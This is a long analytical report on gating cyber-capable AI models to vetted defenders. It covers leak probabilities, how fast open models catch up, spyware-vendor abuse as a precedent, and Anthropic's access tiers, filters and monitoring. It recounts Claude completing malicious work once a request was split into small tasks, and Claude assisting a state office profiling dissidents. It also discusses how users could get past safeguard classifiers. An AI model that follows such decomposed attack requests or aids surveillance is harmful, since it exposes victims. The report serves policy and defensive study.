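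The harm from the sale is hard to measure, and no vulnerability was on offer. A fraudster could use such a list to choose whom to impersonate and whom to approach, and the FBI cannot change the names and jobs of the 80,000 people on it. The case also shows that checking whether a person is suitable is a weak safeguard without checking that the applicant is that person. Anthropic's identity check addresses this gap.

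### How the risk grows with membership

If each of n members independently has a probability p of leaking in a year, the chance that none leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The following figures use an invented p of 0.2%, because nobody has published enough cases to estimate the real rate.

| Members | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in six months | Expected leaks in a year |
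|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 33% | 18% | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 86% | 4 |

Even if members are quite trustworthy and each leaks only once in 500 years of membership on average, a programme with 2,000 members would have about four leaks a year. A developer that plans to admit thousands has to assume that some access will leak and prepare to respond.

Estimates of leak risk also depend on whether a member is an organisation or an individual user. Fifty organisations, each with the Red Team tier's limit of 75 users, would have 3,750 users in total. If each user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 31%.

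The formula assumes that every member is equally risky, but in practice some are much riskier than others. Suppose that 190 of 200 members each have a 0.05% chance of leaking and the other ten each have a 3% chance. The chance of at least one leak is still 33%, but without the ten it falls to 9%. Choosing members carefully can therefore reduce the risk as much as a large cut in their number. However, the ten riskiest may be hospitals or water companies with outdated systems, which also have the most to gain from help.

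Leaks by different members aren't independent either, because members share suppliers. They may keep passwords with the same company, store keys on the same platform or use the same cloud. In the extreme case, all 200 members depend on one login provider, which has a 0.2% chance of a failure that exposes them all, and none of them can leak any other way. The chance of at least one leak drops from 33% to 0.2%, but the expected number of leaking members is still 0.4, because a single failure exposes all 200. The formula can therefore overstate how often something leaks, and it doesn't show how bad the worst year could be.

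The estimate also leaves out the developer's own suppliers, and the Mythos incident came through them. If suppliers have a 5% chance of leaking in a year, the total risk rises from 33% to 36% for 200 members and from 9.5% to 14% for 50. With no members, it is still 5%. A small programme can reduce its risk more by securing its suppliers than by turning away applicants.

A single leak does not necessarily end the defenders' head start, although the formula counts all leaks equally. A stolen account gives one group metered use until somebody notices. If four of 2,000 members' accounts were stolen each year and the provider took 14 days to close each one, outsiders would have 56 days of use, against 730,000 member-days of approved use. A leaked vulnerability gives attackers one flaw, which becomes less useful as users install the patch. A single theft of the model's weights, however, gives the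 thief the whole capability permanently.

The 56 days would be much more serious if the intruder were a capable state. Between April and July, about 200 Glasswing partners reported an average of at least five vulnerabilities each per day. An intruder who matched that rate for 14 days would have 70 flaws. This estimate is probably too high, since partners can scan their own source code and most of the flaws were not serious, but an attacker may need only one or two. The intruder's identity and how quickly the provider notices therefore matter more than whether a leak occurs.

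### How soon open models catch up

Even if a programme never leaks, defenders lose their head start when another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model. AISI's July study estimates how long that takes. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where models have to carry out a long attack by themselves, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. These results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

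The true lag may be shorter, because AISI did not tune the open models for the tasks and so probably underestimated them slightly. It may also be longer, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI counted among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In August, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also thought it was hard to extrapolate from the earlier lag.

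Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of whether open models could follow. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. CAISI is the American government's counterpart to AISI. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working exploits. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

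The other test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, was more worrying. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, about three and a half months before K3, which anyone would soon be able to download. The network was small and poorly defended, with no security staff, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

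Estimates from the autumn of how far open models trail closed ones vary widely. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have trailed by an average of only four months since January. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the closed models of about January or February, before Mythos.

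Commercial testers found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reported in November that the AI evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

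In another November test, two open models matched or beat five commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The Israeli security company A Security ran the test with its own system on web applications, after planting 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek's model found 93% of the flaws and Google's found 86%, a difference of one flaw per application.

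The disagreement comes partly from differences between the tasks. Open models do best at finding planted flaws in small applications and worst at turning a real browser flaw into full control of a machine. The software around the model also matters, since a company can give a weak model good tools and have several copies check one another's work. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) uses this point to argue that smaller open models with better tooling can match frontier models. Its example is Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model. This is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about writing exploits, where K3 was far behind on ExploitBench.

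In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although the testers had planted no route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, the result suggests that the best closed models are again well ahead of what attackers can download.

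### When secrecy stops being worth its cost

Secrecy helps only against attackers who cannot get the same thing elsewhere. It also prevents defensive work that excluded organisations could have done in the meantime. Whether the benefit outweighs this loss depends on which of the three things is secret.

Restricting access to a model's weights is easy to justify. Defenders can find and repair flaws without holding the weights, so the restriction excludes almost nobody, and a theft cannot be reversed. A developer should protect the weights until open models can do the same work, even if it lets everyone else use the model.

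Keeping a vulnerability secret is useful while the vendor prepares a patch. Once the patch is ready, secrecy mostly keeps users from learning that they should install it. The period when secrecy helps is already shrinking, as Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines reflect.

Use of the model by outsiders is the difficult case. At the invented rate of 0.2%, raising membership from 200 to 2,000 would add about 1.8 expected leaks over a six-month head start. If the provider closed each leaked account after 14 days, outsiders would gain about 25 days of use, while 1,800 more defenders would gain six months each. The expansion looks worthwhile for a model that mainly finds flaws. It looks worse for a model that writes reliable exploits, because a single capable intruder could do lasting damage in those 25 days and most of the extra defenders do not need that function.

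If the 4 to 7 month lag had applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and early November. Tests since then suggest that they have come close at finding flaws, but the evidence for full exploits is weaker. In October, Anthropic opened a Mythos model to individuals but reserved exploit development for organisations. That decision fits this evidence, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

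One objection is that the restrictions may be causing the lag. The Decoder suggested that K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits because its developer, Moonshot AI, had trained it on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters keep advanced attack work out of those answers. If so, admitting thousands more users would give rivals more chances to collect answers that include such work, and the lag would shrink. But this explanation depends on an American official's accusation that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model. K3 may instead be weak at exploits because Moonshot did not train it for them.

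A head start also helps little if nobody uses it to fix anything. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Few vendors could have fixed much in that time, since even Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws is more than twice as long. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) pointed to reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were already strained. If repair is the bottleneck, another month of secrecy helps only where there are staff to write and install patches, and the programmes exclude some of the people who could do that work.

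## When approved users turn the tools on others

Misuse by approved users is harder to prevent than a leak, because the seller has already checked and approved the customer. The best-documented cases involve commercial spyware, the intrusion tools that companies sell to governments. Governments say they need it to investigate terrorists and serious criminals, and many do use it that way. But since 2015, leaked files, forensic tests and court cases have shown that some also used it on journalists, activists and political opponents.

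### The chain of controls

Four controls should prevent this misuse. The vendor's government has to license the export, and the customer has to promise in writing how it will use the software. The vendor reviews the customer before the sale and again if someone reports abuse. If the review confirms the abuse, the vendor can end the contract.

In Israel, where several of the best-known vendors started, the defence ministry issues the licences. Its officials can examine the buyer and the product, but they do not see which phones the buyer later attacks, and their government may want good relations with the buyer. The end-use promise is also weak because a government that regards a critical journalist as a security threat can sign it sincerely. Much therefore depends on the vendor's own review of the customer that pays it.

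### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence agencies. It claimed to refuse governments blacklisted by the United Nations, the European Union, NATO or the United States, and to look for signs of human rights abuse before a sale. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files, which let outsiders compare these claims with its invoices and emails.

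The files included a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's intelligence service. When UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur asked about Sudan, the company replied in January 2015 that it had no current business there. It had suspended the account only after the experts began asking.

Hacking Team's review failed in the case of Ethiopia. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had sent the company's spyware to Ethiopian journalists at a news organisation abroad. The researchers identified the software by comparing the malicious files with known samples. Ethiopia remained a customer, and Hacking Team suspended the account only after Citizen Lab described another attack on the same organisation in 2015. Even then, the emails show that managers discussed a new contract and worried that the customer had been careless enough to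 get caught.

Italy began requiring an export licence for this kind of software only around the end of 2014, too late to help. It then gave Hacking Team a general authorisation covering many countries, which it withdrew in spring 2016, months after the leak. The leaked files contain good information on customers and prices but little on victims. Contracts capped the number of devices a customer could infect at once, but this gives only an upper limit on simultaneous infections, not a count of them.

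### Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In July 2021 Amnesty International, the journalism network Forbidden Stories and 17 news organisations published an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed that NSO's customers had selected the numbers as belonging to people of interest. Reporters matched more than 1,000 of them to people in over 50 countries, including at least 189 journalists and 85 human rights activists. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets, and a number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone.

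Amnesty's technicians then examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. They found successful infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, partly because some owners had replaced their phones and Android phones keep fewer of the records the test needs. Citizen Lab reviewed the method and judged it sound. The 37 positive results are 55% of the phones tested, but this rate cannot be applied to all 50,000 numbers because the owners were not a random sample.

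The most reliable large figure comes from WhatsApp, which could see attacks passing through its own service. In 2019 it sued NSO after discovering that someone had used a previously unknown flaw in the app to deliver spyware to about 1,400 users, according to SecurityWeek. A list of 1,223 of them, made public during the case, covered 51 countries and included 456 people in Mexico.

Figures for single countries mostly depend on forensic tests of people who suspected an attack and asked for help, so they are minimums. Dnews' *Ευρωπαϊκή έρευνα για τις υποκλοπές*, a Greek summary of an Italian investigation, cites Citizen Lab's finding of at least 65 targets linked to the Catalan independence movement. In *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*, Smalley (2026) reports that the journalists' lawyers count at least 226 Pegasus attacks on staff of the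 Salvadoran news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021. Attacks became more frequent before the outlet published major investigations. The journalists wanted a California court to make NSO name the customer, but a judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 30 September 2026.

### The WhatsApp judgment

WhatsApp got further because NSO had attacked the company itself, on its own infrastructure. A judge held NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, after finding that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In its order of 17 October 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted that NSO had repeatedly redesigned its software to get around WhatsApp's security fixes.

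In the same order, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages by about 98%, to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. According to Scroll's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*, she did so because courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious. Total damages fell from about $120,000 per targeted user to about $3,200.

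Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group's damages to Meta by 97%* reports that NSO had warned such an injunction could force it out of business. The company is appealing against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), a page about the institute's own brief in the case.

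The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 accounts whose behaviour resembled NSO's earlier testing. She refused on 16 October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because they would help spyware companies avoid detection, and that Hamilton called this a "calculated risk". The order's wording was also a problem because it restricted the creation of new accounts but did not clearly ban NSO from using accounts it already had, as Dreid (2026) explains in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*.

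### Paragon in Italy

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as the careful alternative to NSO. It said it sold its spyware, Graphite, only to democratic governments and that its terms prohibited targeting journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, reported that attackers had used Graphite on about 100 accounts in 20 countries, including seven accounts in Italy, according to Ynet's *Paragon spyware scandal deepens as Italy faces cover-up allegations*. The users WhatsApp notified included Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage, and two founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea.

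Citizen Lab confirmed two further cases through forensic tests in June 2025. The victims were Ciro Pellegrino, a colleague of Cancellato, and a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous. The anonymous journalist's phone had contacted a server that Citizen Lab attributed to Paragon, and the logs on both phones contained the same iMessage account. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* concluded that a single customer had attacked both journalists, because a spyware company normally gives each customer separate infrastructure. This evidence did not identify the customer.

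Italy's parliamentary committee on the intelligence services, COPASIR, acknowledged that the services had used Graphite on activists but judged the surveillance lawful. Paragon and COPASIR disagree about who ended the company's work in Italy. According to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*, Paragon says it offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system on Cancellato, and ended its Italian contracts when they declined. Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* quotes COPASIR as saying that the agencies suspended the software after the uproar and then decided to end the contract.

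No one used the most direct way of finding out who had attacked Cancellato. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) criticised the committee for accepting a visual confirmation when it could have ordered a forensic audit. In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked his phone, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). By June, Paragon had still not answered the requests that prosecutors had sent through Israel, according to Violante's *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026). That fits badly with its earlier offer to help, although a company may have legal reasons to treat a foreign criminal investigation differently from a customer's enquiry.

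Ending one vendor's contract does not end the surveillance either. In November 2026 the rescue organisation Sea-Watch said that analysts had found sophisticated spyware on the phone of its Italian spokesperson, Giorgia Linardi. *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reports that it was apparently not the software known from earlier cases against sea rescuers. Nobody has publicly established who installed it.

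### What the vendors could see and what they earned

Vendors say that they sell to states for lawful investigations, that customers choose the targets, and that they end contracts when they confirm abuse. Some of this is true. NSO said in 2021 that it had ended five customers' contracts since 2016 after investigations, at a cost of more than $100 million. A later filing in the WhatsApp case listed the number of disconnected customers as ten.

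Lawful use is probably also much more common than abuse. Dnews' *Ιταλία*, an article on the growth of spyware in Italy, cites official figures showing that the number of surveillance targets rose from 2,894 in 2021 to 5,611 in 2025. Only a handful of Graphite cases have been confirmed in Italian civil society. But the two figures are not comparable, because the official count covers targets the authorities reported, while the confirmed cases cover people who learned of an attack and had their phones tested.

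The claim that vendors cannot see abuse is weaker. NSO said it needed a customer's cooperation to examine its logs, and Paragon's offer to Italy also suggests the company could check a system but had to ask. Yet vendors can restrict their products in advance. NSO has long said Pegasus cannot attack American phone numbers, and Osservatorio Nessuno quoted COPASIR's statement that Italian numbers were not among those contractually excluded from Graphite surveillance. Blocking journalists is harder than blocking a country code, because a phone number does not reveal its owner's job. Vendors could, however, require customers to let them inspect the logs after a complaint, and cut off access for those who refuse.

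NSO also took a larger part in the attacks than its defence suggests. Filings in the WhatsApp case described a system in which the customer entered a phone number and NSO's technology did the rest. When WhatsApp blocked one exploit, NSO built another, and it charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use one.

That price, for a single annual licence, is more than the roughly $4.4 million that NSO now owes WhatsApp in total. The court case hurt NSO far more through legal fees, publicity and exposure of its methods, and the injunction threatens its business more than the damages do. Still, a vendor immediately loses millions by dropping an abusive customer and will probably never face a court if it keeps one.

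### What governments did about it

In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricts its purchases of American technology. An executive order of March 2023 barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with Intellexa, which sells Predator, a competitor of Pegasus.

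The US government later relaxed parts of this policy. In August 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE lifted a stop-work order on a $2 million contract with Paragon, which had been under review for compliance with the 2023 order. In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people from its Intellexa sanctions after they petitioned and, by its account, showed they had separated themselves from the group. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, stayed on the list. By then American investors had bought both Paragon and NSO, even though NSO was on the blacklist when its sale became public in October.

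Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments. More than 20 states supported the code, including Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, which had all faced spyware scandals. The code has the same weakness as the end-use promise, because each government decides for itself whether an operation complies.

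The strongest result in 2026 came on 26 February, when a Greek criminal court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including Dilian (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). They face up to eight years in prison, though according to Dnews the sentences are suspended while they appeal. Trial records showed that Greek intelligence had also placed nearly a third of Predator's targets in 2020 and 2021 under conventional surveillance. This suggests a link between the state and the spyware's operators, but the court did not establish who had ordered the attacks.

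Governments have done less for victims. In 2023 the European Parliament called for stronger safeguards, free technical help and a fund for victims' legal costs, but Rijtano found that these recommendations were still not in effect three years later. Sellers now face some legal and trade risk, while the customers that chose the targets have faced very little.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

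An AI developer usually runs its model on its own computers or a cloud company's, so it has more control over the model than a spyware vendor has over software installed at an agency.

| | Spyware vendor | Developer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| View of what the customer does | Often none unless the customer shares its logs | Prompts and outputs, except under zero data retention |
| Power to stop it | Can end the contract, withhold updates and sometimes disable the system | Can close the account at once |
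| What the customer keeps afterwards | Data already copied from phones | Exploits, software and lists of flaws already made with the model |
| Outsiders who can detect abuse | Phone makers, messaging companies and forensic laboratories | Few, because an attack seldom reveals which model helped |

The advantage in the table's first two rows depends on the developer recognising abuse in its records, which it often fails to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September account of operations it had disrupted since December 2025, describes several failures. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when he split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. It also complied over many sessions with requests from an office of Chinese state security that was compiling briefings on overseas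 dissidents. In another case, Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside investigators, although the work had passed through its own systems.

Closing an account can also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer required a warrant. The finished system runs on local models inside Mali, so the ban stopped him from developing it further with Claude but did not shut it down. Anthropic also banned a group of Chinese-speaking operators, but only after their automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

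The table's last row may show the most important difference. Much of the abuse of Pegasus and Graphite came to light because WhatsApp and Apple warned users and because Citizen Lab and Amnesty could find traces on phones. This evidence let outsiders contradict the vendors. An exploit written with an AI model looks much like any other, so a victim usually cannot tell that a vetted customer used a model to write it. With a hosted model, the public therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer notices and chooses to disclose.

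### Abuse by verified users

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have confirmed harmful use by a customer it had vetted for cyber work. Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of those models it reported was one case of illicit distillation. Anthropic does not identify any attacker as an approved defender in its accounts of cyber attacks.

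This is good news, but it is weak evidence that vetting works. The most capable models had few users for most of that period, so even a high rate of abuse would have produced few cases. The attacks Anthropic found used its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its verification programme also offered lighter safeguards on some of them, so the statement about Fable and Mythos does not cover every vetted customer.

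Several of the abusers also had backgrounds that might look reassuring on an application. One of the Chinese-speaking operators had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. An attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. Published vulnerability research, which counts in an applicant's favour, shows skill but doesn't show that the applicant uses it only with permission.

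Anthropic also banned an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. Such a company could honestly describe itself as an intelligence or security business, so checking its identity would not be enough to keep it out.

An investigator might blame the wrong party. ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks with an AI key stolen from one victim, and the activity would have appeared under that customer's name. A developer that traces an attack to a vetted account therefore has to rule out theft before accusing the owner, and an owner who did run the attack can claim the key was stolen.

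### Offensive use by government customers

The most important reports concern the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside it to adapt the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says it was unclear whether the model was being used in active campaigns, and whether the engineers were helping with live hacking. The NSA would not confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. Other outlets' stories, including Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*, repeat the report and are not separate confirmation.

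The NSA was reportedly one of the first organisations to get Mythos under Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic presented as defensive. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first tested its own systems, then moved on to finding vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive use. The model needed much the same skills for each step. If this account is correct, nobody had to deceive Anthropic, because its engineers were there.

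This would therefore probably not count as misuse under Anthropic's rules. In its February dispute with the Pentagon, the company asked for two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, as Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. Neither exception covers hacking a foreign network. An American official would call such an operation lawful intelligence work, much as COPASIR called the surveillance of Italian activists lawful. In both cases, the customer's own state decides whether the use is lawful.

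Supporters argue that rival states will use similar models, so refusing the NSA would only leave it behind. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. That is a reasonable case for giving an intelligence agency the model, but not for admitting it to a programme for defenders. An agency that wants to use a flaw in Microsoft's software faces the same conflict as L3Harris did, because reporting the flaw would protect everyone else but ruin the agency's own exploit. The NSA's two missions conflict in this way, though there is no public evidence that it has withheld a flaw that Mythos found.

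The vendor may also be unable to cut off such a customer. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, but the White House imposed those limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Earlier, when Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. An AI developer that refuses its own government risks much more than the lost contract a small spyware vendor risks by refusing a foreign customer.

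OpenAI describes its work for governments and NATO as defensive, and no public report contradicts this. It has supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber centre, in which participants used Daybreak while building and testing AI agents for cyber operations. The exercise itself harms nobody, and red teams need practice, but participants who learn to direct these agents could later use the same skills in real attacks, with models that OpenAI does not host.

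## Technical and contractual controls on approved users

After admitting a user to a restricted model, the developer still checks who is logging in, limits what the account can do, filters requests, monitors use and can close the account. It may also be able to trace outputs, and a contract backs up all of these measures. Most of these controls work better against leakage than against misuse, because an outsider with a stolen account has to get past checks that a dishonest customer has already passed.

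### Identity, credentials and tiers

The identity check protects against impostors, like the one who joined InfraGard, and gives the developer a named person to pursue later. It reveals little about that person's intentions. It also covers few of the people who will use the model, because for an organisation Anthropic verifies only the business and the administrator who applies. The administrator can then add colleagues without a new application, although in the Red Team and Specialized tiers they must belong to the team described in the original application. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on the Team plan it covers everybody in the account. Anthropic therefore depends on the employer to know who is using the model.

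The next control ties each login to a person, device or machine, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Anthropic enforces part of this through Claude Console, where companies manage the programs that use its models. A workspace there gets no restricted access until its settings comply. The two upper tiers must switch off API keys in the Console, and the Defense tier must do so from 15 December. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived pass. Until 15 December, Defense keys expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, a quarter of the time that outsiders used Mythos Preview.

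Software cannot check everything, so Anthropic has to rely on organisations' statements that they have carried out background checks and control the devices their testers use. Tying a login to a device fails if an attacker controls that device, because the requests still come from the approved device. It also does not stop employees from misusing their own logins.

Access tiers limit the harm a thief or dishonest employee can do with an account. Anthropic advises customers to give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give no access at all to staff who do no security work. It also strictly enforces the limits of 75 and 25 users. In Claude Console, a customer that exceeds its limit loses restricted access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

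An access tier restricts the kind of work users can do much more effectively than the targets they choose. Breaking into a client's network is much the same as breaking into a stranger's, and the model usually has only the tester's word that the owner agreed to the test. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, though a careful abuser can get around the last ban by not stating the intent.

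### What the filter stops in each tier

Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test of Claude Opus 5.5, with five runs at each of ten challenges, is the clearest evidence of how much protection the safeguard classifier adds in each tier. Help Net Security reported three sets of results, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) added the success rate without safeguards.

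| Setting | Runs blocked | Runs completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the run | 4 | 8% |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 68% |
| No safeguards | Filter switched off | No count published | 67.6% |

The last two rates are effectively the same, though the comparison is rough. Fifty runs cannot produce exactly 67.6%, so Anthropic must have used a different number of runs or another way of averaging for the last row. Even if the runs were independent, 34 successes in only 50 runs would be compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 79%. The test could have missed a small effect of the Red Team filter, but not a large one.

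Even in the Defense tier, a persistent user might get through. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success. That is probably too pessimistic for most tasks, because all four successes could have come from the same challenge, in which case repetition would help mainly with that challenge. A user who made 20 attempts would also trigger about 18 blocks on average, so the filter can also serve as an alarm. However, a block "at some point" may come after the model has already produced something useful.

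In the Red Team tier, Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, but none of the ten challenges triggered a block. ETV Bharat treats the result without safeguards as representing Specialized Access, which has the fewest blocks.

The test supports the conclusion that each tier's settings allow about as much as Anthropic intended. It did not measure how well Anthropic chooses its customers or notices abuse, so it does not fully support the confidence Anthropic draws from the results that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. A filter that lets an authorised tester work without interruption will also let an unauthorised one do so, because their requests can be identical. In the upper tiers, vetting, monitoring and contracts therefore have to prevent nearly all misuse. Anthropic acknowledged in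 June that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and knew of no other developer that had.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Providers can use logs to detect both stolen accounts and dishonest users, particularly when they can compare requests over time. Zero data retention rules out that comparison, so a provider can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives the example of an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

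On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers using Mythos-class models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records every access in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

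These precautions are reasonable, but many customers have confidentiality duties that apply however careful the supplier is. Banks hold information that could move markets, and law firms hold privileged documents. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and might harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

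Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to resolve this conflict. It works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and the customer keeps them for 30 days.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the stored data from time to time. It looks for patterns across sessions, such as attempts to develop attack tools or signs that someone has stolen a credential.
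3. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm and identifies the conversations concerned but does not contain their text.
4. The customer's security staff read those conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but it cannot see the conversations.

Anthropic announced EFS in September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. According to Help Net Security, it is available on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Vetted customers in the Cyber Verification Program, whose work most needs monitoring, cannot yet count on it because they must wait for general availability.

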